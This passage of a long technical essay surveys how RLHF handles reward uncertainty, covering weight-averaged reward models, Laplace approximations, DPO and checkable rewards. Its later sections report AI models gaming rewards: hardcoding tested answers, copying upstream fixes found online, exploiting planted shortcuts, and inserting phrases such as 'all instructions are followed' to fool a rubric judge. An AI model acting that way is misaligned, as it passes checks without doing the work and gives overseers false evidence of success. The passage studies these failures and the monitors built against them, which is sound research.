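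Weight averaging works here because models fine-tuned from the same starting point stay close enough together that the points between them are also good models. This similarity also made ensembles poor at measuring uncertainty. Averaging the weights of unrelated neural networks would normally produce a useless network.

In a summarization test, a language model trained against a weight-averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against a single reward model, according to an automated judge. Averaging up to ten reward models improved the results and delayed over-optimization. The method also reduced the influence of wrong labels. Each reward model memorizes these labels differently, so averaging the weights tends to cancel out the memorization, whereas an ensemble that averages scores retains it.

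Google used Ramé and colleagues' method in its open-weight Gemma models. *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first generation, describes a reward function fitted with the Bradley–Terry model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists an improved version of the method. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 used weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, along with rewards for code that ran correctly and for right answers to math problems.

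Gemma 3 is at most a borderline case of uptake. Google fitted several plausible reward models to train it, but averaging them removed the disagreement that would have measured uncertainty. The result was closer to the center of the posterior than to the spread Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted.

Savings in compute can explain why Google preferred weight averaging to a full ensemble, but not why it also discarded the uncertainty estimates. By 2024, researchers had methods that kept these estimates while using little more compute than a single reward model.

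### Cheaper ways to keep the uncertainty

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared a single reward model with three separate reward models and with one shared model that had three linear heads. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score, and the reward models in training had 1.3 billion parameters. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The paper reports that the three heads counteracted this decline, and that adding many more would take little extra computation.

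The Laplace approximation needs only one set of weights. Suppose the language model represents a prompt and an answer as a list of numbers, $z$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $\theta^\top z$. The developer finds the most probable weights and approximates the posterior around them with a normal distribution. In the simplified version that *RewardUQ* tested, the uncertainty about an answer's reward is

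$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D}(z_w-z_l)(z_w-z_l)^\top$$

where $z_w$ and $z_l$ represent the preferred and rejected answers in a comparison, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior.

Suppose a representation has only two numbers and $\lambda=1$. In each of 100 comparisons, the two answers differ by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second. The uncertainty about an answer with $z=(1,0)$ is about 0.10. For an answer with $z=(0,1)$ it is 1, the same as before anyone collected data, as with lava in Alice's case. With a representation of 4,096 numbers, $H$ has about 17 million entries, so the calculation adds little to the computing resources a reward model needs.

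The method can only measure uncertainty about differences that the representation preserves. If the language model represents a strange answer the same way as an ordinary one, $u$ will be low for both. Lavaland's classifier had the same defect.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applied the Laplace approximation to LoRA adapters, which also let the representation change. Its example of over-optimization is an answer about corporate giving that breaks down into repeating "quality and quality." The paper used the uncertainty estimates to choose among sampled answers and reports that this reduced over-optimization.

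Most such papers test one method, but RewardUQ compared four: ensembles of small heads, ensembles of LoRA adapters, a Laplace approximation on a linear head, and a method that randomly switches off parts of a model's final representation. The researchers trained reward models on three sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, the largest from Tülu 3. The base models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but they used the LoRA and switching-off methods only on models of up to 4 billion because those methods take a lot of computation.

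They counted a prediction as confident if the plausible ranges for the two answers' rewards did not overlap, then raised a method's score for confident correct predictions and lowered it for confident mistakes. The linear head scored highest in most settings but scored below the ensemble of small heads on the 62,000 comparisons. The size of the base model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Small heads and the linear head, which leave the base model unchanged, did much better when that model had already learned to predict preferences.

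These findings weaken the cost explanation for recent years, since the cheapest method was often the best. The Allen Institute's own comparisons were enough to fit reward models with uncertainty estimates, so it did not lack the data either. But RewardUQ did not train any language models against these reward models, so a developer would still have to find out whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better assistants.

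### How averaging over rewards can make a model bolder

A developer with good uncertainty estimates also has to decide how to use them. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) that one natural Bayesian calculation gives an answer a higher score when its reward is more uncertain.

They begin with the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, in which the reference model is the prior over answers. Training then resembles updating on the news that an answer is "optimal," which has probability $e^{r/\beta}$ for an answer with reward $r$. (Here $\beta$ is the KL coefficient, and the rewards are shifted so that the highest possible one is zero.) When $r$ is uncertain, the rules of probability require averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over its possible values. The trained model is the same as if the answer had a known reward of

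$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

The exponential curve bends upward, so a possible high reward adds more to the average than an equally likely low reward takes away. The effective reward is therefore never below the mean. If the reward is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the effective reward equals $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

To get caution, Hahami and colleagues introduce an imaginary adversary who can replace the posterior with a less favorable distribution, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The adversary's best choice gives

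$$\tilde r_{\text{rob}}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

For a normal distribution this is $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, the same adjustment with the sign reversed. With $\beta=0.5$, the adjustment equals the variance:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Adjustment, $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Optimistic reward | 1.04 | 1.84 |
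| Pessimistic reward | 0.96 | 0.56 |

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either answer. A model trained on the mean rewards would give B about 1.5 times as often as A. Under the optimistic rule, it would give B five times as often as A, mostly because the reward model's estimate for B is more uncertain. Under the pessimistic rule, it would give A about 2.2 times as often as B.

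Representing uncertainty and acting cautiously are therefore separate decisions. A company that used a posterior with the optimistic rule would have trained its language model to favor answers whose reward estimates were highly uncertain. That can be useful for collecting new labels, but it is dangerous when the reward model is fixed.

The three rules that Coste and colleagues tested are versions of the pessimistic formula. The formula approaches the mean when $\beta$ is very large and the worst case when $\beta$ is very small. For a normal distribution, it matches their penalty for disagreement with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$, so developers don't seem to need to tune $\lambda$.

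However, the match with practice is poor. Coste and colleagues' KL coefficient of 0.01 would imply a $\lambda$ of 50, but they used 0.1 in one set of reinforcement learning runs. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning $\lambda$ by hand may have compensated for badly calibrated ensembles. They also acknowledge that they set the adversary's coefficient equal to the KL coefficient for simplicity, and that the two need not be equal. The variance is also hard to estimate, since with five ensemble members the typical error is about 71% of the variance. The paper contains no training experiments, so it clarifies what the rules assume but doesn't show which works best.

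### A tenfold saving in simulated labels

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to using uncertainty to choose comparisons. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on fewer than 20,000 comparisons and matched the performance of ordinary RLHF with 200,000. At Gleave and Irving's figure of five minutes per comparison, this would save about 15,000 hours of work.

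Their reward model has one main head, which gives a point estimate, and 100 more that measure uncertainty. Each of the 100 adds the output of a trained network to that of a random network that never changes. The random networks make the heads' outputs differ at first, and training brings them together only where there are data. All the extra components increased the number of parameters by well under 5%.

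For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, which form 120 pairs. The 100 heads each predict which answer in a pair would win, and the system requests a label for the pair they disagree about most. In one example, the prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The heads disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral." They disagreed least about "Positive" and "Positive sentiment," and a label for that pair would have given the reward model almost no new information.

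Uncertainty was responsible for only part of the saving. The ordinary RLHF baseline collected all its labels on answers from the starting model. The new method updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels, so it kept learning about the language model's current answers. The researchers also added a small positive constant to each training signal, because performance eventually collapsed without it. A version with these two changes but randomly chosen pairs already did much better than the baseline. (Versions without a reward model were not competitive.) Choosing pairs by disagreement improved the results further, but the paper shows this gain only in a plot and doesn't give a separate number for it.

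All the labels were simulated by a reward model that Google had trained on real human feedback. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model. The simulated labeler chose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, just as the learning system assumed. Mindermann and colleagues' simulated Alice provided the same advantage. Human raters fit such assumptions less well because they get tired, disagree with one another and reward broken links.

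The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold gain in label efficiency, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted curves to their results and projected that a million labels chosen by their method would match a billion under ordinary RLHF. They had only 200,000 training prompts, with one label each, so the projection for ordinary RLHF assumes 5,000 times as many labels as they had.

It is not clear why this method succeeded where Gleave and Irving's had failed. Its 100 heads also share one pretrained model, so shared pretraining does not rule out every use of uncertainty. The random networks may have kept the heads different enough. Another possible reason is that the system chose among new answers from the current model, whereas Gleave and Irving used a fixed pool of comparisons, which they warned might hide the benefits of choosing well. Human labels may also be harder to learn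 from than simulated ones.

If the saving holds up with human raters, neither high cost nor low returns could explain why a company would ignore reward uncertainty when it collects comparisons. This reasoning would hardly apply to decisions made before 2026, when the published evidence suggested the opposite, and nine months is a short time for a company to change its training and report the change.

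Even full adoption would bring back only one use of the posterior. The language model trained on the main head's scores, and the other 100 heads were never used to lower the reward of an answer whose score was uncertain. Christiano and colleagues had used their ensemble of reward models in much the same way in 2017.

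## From 2023: Direct preference optimization and the implicit reward

Ensembles, small heads and the Laplace approximation all measure uncertainty in a separate reward model. In May 2023, Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which merges the last two stages of RLHF by training the language model directly on comparisons. Developers who use DPO have no separate reward model whose uncertainty they could measure, which may be another reason Bayesian reward inference had limited uptake.

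### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from RLHF's objective. For any reward $r$, the best language model under the KL penalty, now with its normalizing constant written out, is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would require summing over every possible response, and there are far too many, so RLHF uses reinforcement learning to approximate $\pi_r$ by trial and error.

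Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The reward is high for responses that the trained model gives more often than the reference model does. $Z(x)$ is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting the difference into the usual loss for a reward model gives the DPO loss:

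$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad h_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the implicit reward, which depends only on probabilities that the two language models can compute.

Suppose $\beta=0.1$, and partway through training the model is 1.5 times as likely as the reference model to give the preferred response and 0.8 times as likely to give the rejected one. The implicit rewards are $0.1\times\ln 1.5\approx 0.041$ and $0.1\times\ln 0.8\approx -0.022$. The margin is about 0.063, which gives a predicted probability of 0.516 that a person would choose the preferred response. A predicted probability of 0.73 would require a margin of 1, so the model's odds of giving the preferred response over the rejected one would have to be about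 22,000 times the reference model's.

Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The size of the step depends on the probability the model currently gives to the rejected response being the better one, which is 0.484 here. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

Rafailov et al. (2023) also proved, under mild assumptions, that DPO can express any reward the Bradley–Terry model could have learned, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Rewards that differ only by such a term predict the same choices and lead to the same best language model, and every group of these equivalent rewards includes one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

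DPO worked well in the original tests, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries of Reddit posts over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning at its best setting. DPO was also much simpler to run, since the language model doesn't generate text during training.

### A posterior over language models

DPO rewrites the reward in terms of the language model's probabilities, but people's comparisons still leave that reward uncertain. Each plausible reward corresponds to a different language model, so a posterior over rewards becomes a posterior over language models.

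DPO also removes the step where a developer would most naturally use uncertainty about the reward. In RLHF, the reward model scores new answers during training, and the developer can lower the more uncertain scores. DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs without scoring new answers. A developer can still compute the implicit reward of a new answer, but that score comes from the same model the developer is trying to check.

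Like standard reward modeling, DPO produces a point estimate. It is more accurate to call DPO maximum likelihood than to describe it, as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) does, as finding the peak of a posterior over language models with a prior that favors those close to the reference. The loss above has no separate term for a prior, because the reference model appears only inside the reward.

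Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) showed in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that the missing prior matters when data are scarce. Preference datasets often contain only one judgment of each pair. The loss for that pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so the best fit is an infinite margin, with the rejected response at probability zero. Changing $\beta$ affects how quickly training approaches this fit, but not the fit itself. For a Bayesian with a standard normal prior on the margin, the most probable margin after one comparison is only about 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% chance that a person would choose the same way again.

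The loss also depends only on how the two responses compare. Fisch and colleagues at Google proved in a simplified setting that some language models that minimize this loss put nearly all their probability on responses absent from the training data, so even the preferred responses can become very unlikely. A separate reward model can overfit too, but they argued that developers can regularize it more easily.

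### Two meanings of "Bayesian"

Papers on language models often use the word "Bayesian" for methods that keep no posterior over rewards. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the KL penalty in Bayesian terms, with $\pi_r$ as the posterior. Training is then variational inference, a search for the distribution closest to $\pi_r$ among those the language model can represent.

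The KL penalty would be useful even with a perfect reward, because without it the language model that maximizes reward would produce only the highest-scoring text.

Because this posterior is over responses, it stays spread out even when the reward is certain. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, and A's reward is known for certain to be 0.1 higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the posterior gives A 73% of the time and B 27%. B's 27% comes from the reference model, since there is no doubt about which answer is better. Korbak and colleagues discussed errors in the reward model separately, as a limitation of RLHF. DPO uses the same formula for $\pi_r$, so it also performs Bayesian inference over responses, but not over reward functions.

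*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) trains several expert models and uses variational inference to infer a distribution over which expert best accounts for each comparison. This can represent people who want different things, but it doesn't measure how sure the developer should be about any one expert's reward.

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the Berkeley work and builds on Ramachandran and Amir's method. It adds a head to the language model and trains the two together. After each token (a word or part of a word), the head outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the reward. Cai and colleagues reported better results than DPO. They attributed the improvement to learning from each text separately and from its intermediate steps, not to caution about uncertain rewards. The part of their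 training that separates preferred from rejected responses uses only the mean reward.

### Adding caution to DPO

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) tried to make DPO itself more cautious. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, they subtracted an uncertainty penalty $u$ from the reward and rederived the DPO loss. The margin inside the loss then gains an extra term, $u(y_w)-u(y_l)$. If the two responses are equally uncertain, this term is zero and the penalty has no effect, however large the uncertainty.

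Their preferred version multiplies each implicit reward by a factor that grows with its uncertainty. If the factor is 2 for both responses, the margin of 0.063 from the earlier example counts as 0.126, so the language model needs to change less to reach the same loss. This version did better than ordinary DPO on Anthropic's comparisons, but only with GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. The uncertainty estimates also came from an ensemble of reward models, which DPO was supposed to make unnecessary.

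Fisch and colleagues reintroduced a separate reward model and trained the language model so that the differences between its implicit rewards matched those of the reward model. In a more cautious version, they used a family of plausible reward models and aimed for the largest improvement under the least favorable one. The reward models scored the training pairs only once, before training, which kept most of DPO's simplicity. The method performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and better on biased data.

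Caution is also possible without a reward model. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the comparisons into separate subsets and trained a LoRA adapter on each with a modified DPO loss. The combined model bases each answer's probability on the lowest probability any ensemble member gives it. A hypothetical example with three members and three possible answers follows.

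| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members 1 and 2 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Member 3 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Average of the three | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| Lowest of the three, rescaled | 67% | 17% | 17% |

The rule favors A because all the members find it acceptable. (The example leaves out a correction that puts the members' implicit rewards on a common scale.)

To sample from the combined model, the system draws an answer from one member and keeps it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that answer, divided by the probability given by the member that drew it. In this example it would keep 60% of its draws. When the members disagree more, it discards more answers and takes longer to respond. The method improved on DPO for models with 7, 8 and 34 billion parameters. But every member has to evaluate answers each time a user makes a request, whereas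 an uncertainty penalty in RLHF adds computation only during training.

A less demanding option is to change the distance penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a proof that replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence makes DPO robust to over-optimization. Barla and colleagues objected that this guarantee assumes the responses in the dataset came from the reference model. Developers often train on responses from other companies' models, such as GPT-4, whose probabilities they can't see. Distance from the reference model is then a poor guide to where the data are scarce.

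Keeping many language models also takes less running time and memory than it used to. In *POETS*, Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026) trained an ensemble whose members share nearly all their parameters and differ only in small adapters on the last layer. The method weights each new data point at random, separately for each member, so the members learn from slightly different data. An ensemble of sixteen took 7.7% more running time and 16.8% more memory than a single model. Menet and colleagues describe the ensemble as an approximate posterior over implicit rewards.

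They explored by having a randomly chosen member of the ensemble write each answer. They tested this on tasks such as designing proteins, solving math problems and writing code, and used no human comparisons. The ensemble may be less useful for human preferences, where the main difficulty is often an error that every member shares.

Measuring uncertainty in DPO's implicit reward doesn't require an ensemble. The switching-off method in *RewardUQ* does it with a DPO-trained model by recording how much the implicit reward changes. This worked better than small heads or a Laplace approximation when the researchers started from general-purpose language models.

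Good estimates may still bring little benefit. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) used held-out comparisons to estimate a plausible range for the reward differences between responses, then trained for the worst case within it. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the method predicted 66.6% of pairwise preferences correctly, compared with 66.5% for ordinary DPO. Its sets of plausible rankings were 2.78% smaller at the same requested level of coverage. These gains are small for a method that needs a preliminary model and a separate set of labeled data. Liu and colleagues also proved that the ranges can introduce a bias that more unlabeled prompts won't remove.

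### What developers adopted

Developers' reports show that DPO spread quickly, but often alongside a reward model.

| Model | Direct training on preferences | Separate learned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | None reported | Selects answers to imitate and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning |
| Llama 3 | DPO | Selects answers to imitate |
| Tülu 3 | DPO | None among the three main stages |
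| Gemma 3 | None reported | Weight-averaged models supply rewards for reinforcement learning |
| OLMo 3 | DPO | None among the three main stages |
| Ministral 3 | Online DPO | Scores the model's new answers |

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used reward models to pick the best of several answers for the language model to imitate, and later added reinforcement learning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using DPO with $\beta=0.1$ instead of reinforcement learning. Meta repeated the process over several rounds, mostly using the newest comparisons, and still used a reward model to pick answers for imitation. According to the review *LLMs4All* (2025), Meta also tried PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better.

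The Allen Institute's OLMo 3 follows the same three stages as Tülu 3, with DPO as the second. The third uses checkable rewards, which DPO cannot use directly because it learns only from preferences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a heuristic produced 125,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs, GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000, and 10,000 covered multi-turn conversations.

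A faulty proxy could still cause problems after DPO removed the separate reward model. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model became more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users after DPO, and later reinforcement learning did not undo this. The effect was smaller in a version trained only on the GPT-4.1 pairs than in one trained only on pairs from the heuristic. It therefore depended on the source of the preferences, which a posterior fitted to either set alone might not have shown.

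Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) applies an online version of DPO after reinforcement learning to improve the model's conversation. The language model writes new answers during training, and a reward model scores them. For reasoning models, Mistral removes the chain of thought before scoring. A developer using this approach could apply an uncertainty penalty to the scores, much as in RLHF.

DPO appeared too late to explain why developers first chose a point estimate, but it may have entrenched that choice, especially at the Allen Institute, where preference training no longer involved a separate reward model. This explanation doesn't depend on a profit motive. Research on the alternatives was also slow. In 2026, nearly three years after DPO appeared, Barla and colleagues still described cautious ensembles as unexplored with the method.

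Yet developers who kept reward models could have used uncertainty, and the evidence that they did is no better than for developers who dropped them. Google fitted several reward models for Gemma 3 but averaged them, which removed their disagreement. Meta used DPO for Llama 3 but could still have penalized answers with uncertain rewards when it chose which ones the model should imitate. The lack of a separate reward model therefore explains at most part of why point estimates persisted.

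### Online training with and without a reward model

Developers may also have reasons unrelated to uncertainty for keeping a reward model. In March 2026 work at Google DeepMind, Asghari and colleagues tried updating a 9-billion-parameter language model directly from a stream of new comparisons, as some earlier researchers had suggested. Their best version without a reward model did somewhat better than ordinary RLHF on a fixed dataset, but it was not competitive with their online method that used a reward model.

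That online method used a single reward estimate with no measure of uncertainty, so the comparison shows the value of the reward model alone. One likely reason for the gap is that a reward model gets more training out of each label. For each prompt in a batch of 64, the simulated labeler compared two of the language model's 16 answers. The reward model then picked the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 as an additional training pair. It also supplied such a pair for each of 64 further prompts that had no labels. Learning directly from the comparisons would have used only the 64 labeled pairs.

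The paper plots the result for the best version the researchers could find, so a better direct method may exist. If the result holds with human raters, developers who move to online training will have a practical reason to bring back the separate reward model, where they could also measure uncertainty.

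## From 2024: Checkable rewards, written rules and inference after training

In the last training stage of both Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, a program computes the rewards, for example by comparing the model's final answer with a known one. Tülu 3 introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this approach, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. Most open reasoning models now rely on it, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of the errors such programs make.

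One explanation for the divergence is that developers passed over inverse reward design because RLHF had no written reward to invert. Checkable rewards are a good test of this explanation because designers write them. If it is correct, the method should have spread once developers again had written rewards and known training environments.

### A test suite as a proxy

Suppose a developer wants a language model to write a function that returns the *n*th prime number. The test suite checks that the 1st prime is 2, the 5th is 11 and the 10th is 29. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes all three tests and 0 otherwise. One program searches for primes by division. Another stores those three answers in a table and returns 0 for any other input. Both earn the full reward, but only the first can find the 100th prime, 541. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what models learn from rewarded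 misbehavior, counts such hardcoding, and any other way of passing tests without solving the task, as a reward hack.

The developer probably had honest attempts at the problem in mind when choosing the tests. In such attempts, passing the tests and solving the task nearly always go together, so the choice of tests is no evidence about whether the developer would accept a table of answers. For the same reason, Alice's reward was no evidence about lava.

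Rubrics extend written rewards to tasks without a single right answer. A designer lists criteria, a language model judges each one, and a formula combines the judgments into a number, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a rubric for training a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the average times five gives a score of up to 25. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and awards 0 or 25. The designers combined the rubric and the check in a 9 to 1 ratio. If those are the weights in an average, a prediction that averages 4 on the rubric but fails the check gets 18, and one that averages 3 but passes gets 16. The formula is only the designers' attempt to write down what they wanted, so it may rank these two predictions wrongly.

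### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Models do exploit these rewards. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a coding model with reinforcement learning and tested it on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. On average, the model passed the tests without a shortcut in 40.2% of attempts and with one in another 28.6%. One shortcut was finding the original programmers' fix online. In an earlier analysis of training data, attempts that retrieved a solution this way passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts.

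The team then added a monitor that searched each attempt's commands, network use and edits for suspicious patterns, and reduced the reward when it found one. Honest passes rose to 60.5% and passes by shortcut fell to 0.6%. However, the same monitor also produced these measurements, so a shortcut that matched none of its patterns would have counted as an honest pass.

Agents also take shortcuts outside training. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave them machine-learning tasks with shortcuts planted in the data, such as near-copies of test examples. Judges classified the final solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions. Because the researchers planted the shortcuts, this rate doesn't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

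Rubrics have similar problems. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model learned to add sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving high scores. The researchers report that they solved the problem by training a better judge and adding two criteria that check for such tricks.

A better judge can't supply a criterion the designer forgot. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separated the two kinds of failure by training against one judge and evaluating with a panel of three stronger ones. Even with a stronger judge in training, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. This is the closest parallel to Alice's problem, since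 the judge may have applied every written criterion correctly.

Some reward errors don't cause this kind of damage. Gupta and Joshi find that how often a checker is wrong matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the mistake. In one study they cite, a model trained with the wrong reward on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% for accurate rewards. In another, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python," and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that some errors even help. If a model is already much more likely to give a mediocre answer than an excellent one, training can stall on the mediocre answer, so wrongly giving that answer a low reward can speed up learning. The full title of "A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough" goes further and calls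 training robust to erroneous rewards.

These results narrow the case for inferring what designers meant. Such inference would help little with random errors, which mostly slow learning. It could help with tables of answers and missing criteria, because a model can find these and keep using them.

### Has anyone inverted these rewards?

No developer appears to have published a training recipe that applies inverse reward design to tests or rubrics. Gupta and Joshi list ten families of remedies for checker errors, including stronger checkers, audits of the data and detectors for hacking. None infers the intended reward from the written one. The nearest corrects for known error rates. If a checker accepts a fraction $f_+$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $f_-$ of right ones, its average reward is

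$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=f_+ + (1-f_+-f_-)\,r^*$$

where $r^*$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $f_+=0.1$ and $f_-=0.2$, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. A developer who knows the two rates can undo this shrinkage. But the formula assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, whereas a table of the tested answers passes every time. As training makes such tables more common, the error rates change too.

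Some research outside language models comes closer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty, 2025) keeps a hand-written reward and learns a correction to add to it. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this took far fewer human comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Unlike inverse reward design, the method learns the correction from new comparisons and does not model what the designer had in mind. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the true reward as a random variable, but analyzes an agent that still optimizes the proxy.

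Uncertainty estimates for reward models don't transfer easily either. Several reward models can score a strange answer differently, but a unit test normally returns the same result each time it runs. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowered the weight of rewards when value estimates or simulated annotators disagreed, and reported up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents in gridworlds and simulated robot tasks. The method assumes that rewards are most wrong where this disagreement is greatest. If the annotators were copies of the same three tests, the table of answers would pass every one, so their scores would not differ.

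Inverting a test suite is also difficult because the inferred reward has to be one that a computer can evaluate. This was not a problem in Lavaland, where every candidate for the true reward was a set of weights that the robot could apply to any square. For the prime-number function, the most plausible candidate is "returns the right answer for every *n*." It is easy to work out that the developer probably wants this, but a training program can't check every *n*, which is why the developer wrote three tests.

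Developers can often do this more directly by improving the tests. The Qwen team built a judge that explores a task's code and decides whether the tests match the written instructions. On human-labeled tasks, 76% of those it judged to match did match, and it found 87% of all the matching ones. The team used it to remove bad tasks before training, which improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. The judge compares a proxy with a statement of intent, much as the Berkeley researchers wanted, but its verdict is used to keep or drop the task, and training doesn't use a distribution over possible intentions.

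After each training interval, a model also reviewed recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor's list of patterns. In He and Dragan's work, a machine searched for situations in which a designer's reward would fail, whereas here the model in training finds the failures by exploiting them.

Repairing tests can introduce new errors. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) calls a task hackable if its tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the correct one. The study used language models to write additional tests to close such gaps, but 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct patch. A developer who used them unchecked would have penalized correct answers.

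The lack of a written reward therefore explains less of the limited uptake than it seemed to. Written rewards have been central to training reasoning models for about two years, and there is plenty of evidence that models exploit them, but developers have responded by patching the rewards. Two years may be too short for a method to spread, and companies don't publish everything they do. Still, other obstacles remained, including the computation needed to consider alternative rewards. Developers can also watch a model fail and revise its tests, while inverse reward design was meant for a robot that encounters lava after its designer has finished writing the reward.

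### Trusting a proxy only where it has worked

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) is the closest successor to inverse reward design within reward-hacking research. Like the 2017 paper, which Dragan also co-wrote, *Correlated Proxies* argues that designers imagine a range of behavior and write a reward that works for it. Its method drops the posterior and keeps the trained system close to the behavior for which the proxy was a good guide.

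Their definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy $\tilde R$ is acceptable if its correlation $\rho$ with the true reward $R$ is positive across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short travel times under normal driving. Self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the highway on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

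The definition leads to a guarantee. Put both rewards on a scale where their standard deviation under the base policy is 1. The proxy then equals $\rho$ times the true reward plus an unrelated remainder with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. A new policy can raise its proxy score by improving the true reward or by exploiting the remainder. The second kind of gain can't exceed the remainder's standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the base policy:

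$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{base}}}-1\right]$$

Subtracting the largest possible false gain leaves a lower bound on the real one:

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})}\Big)$$

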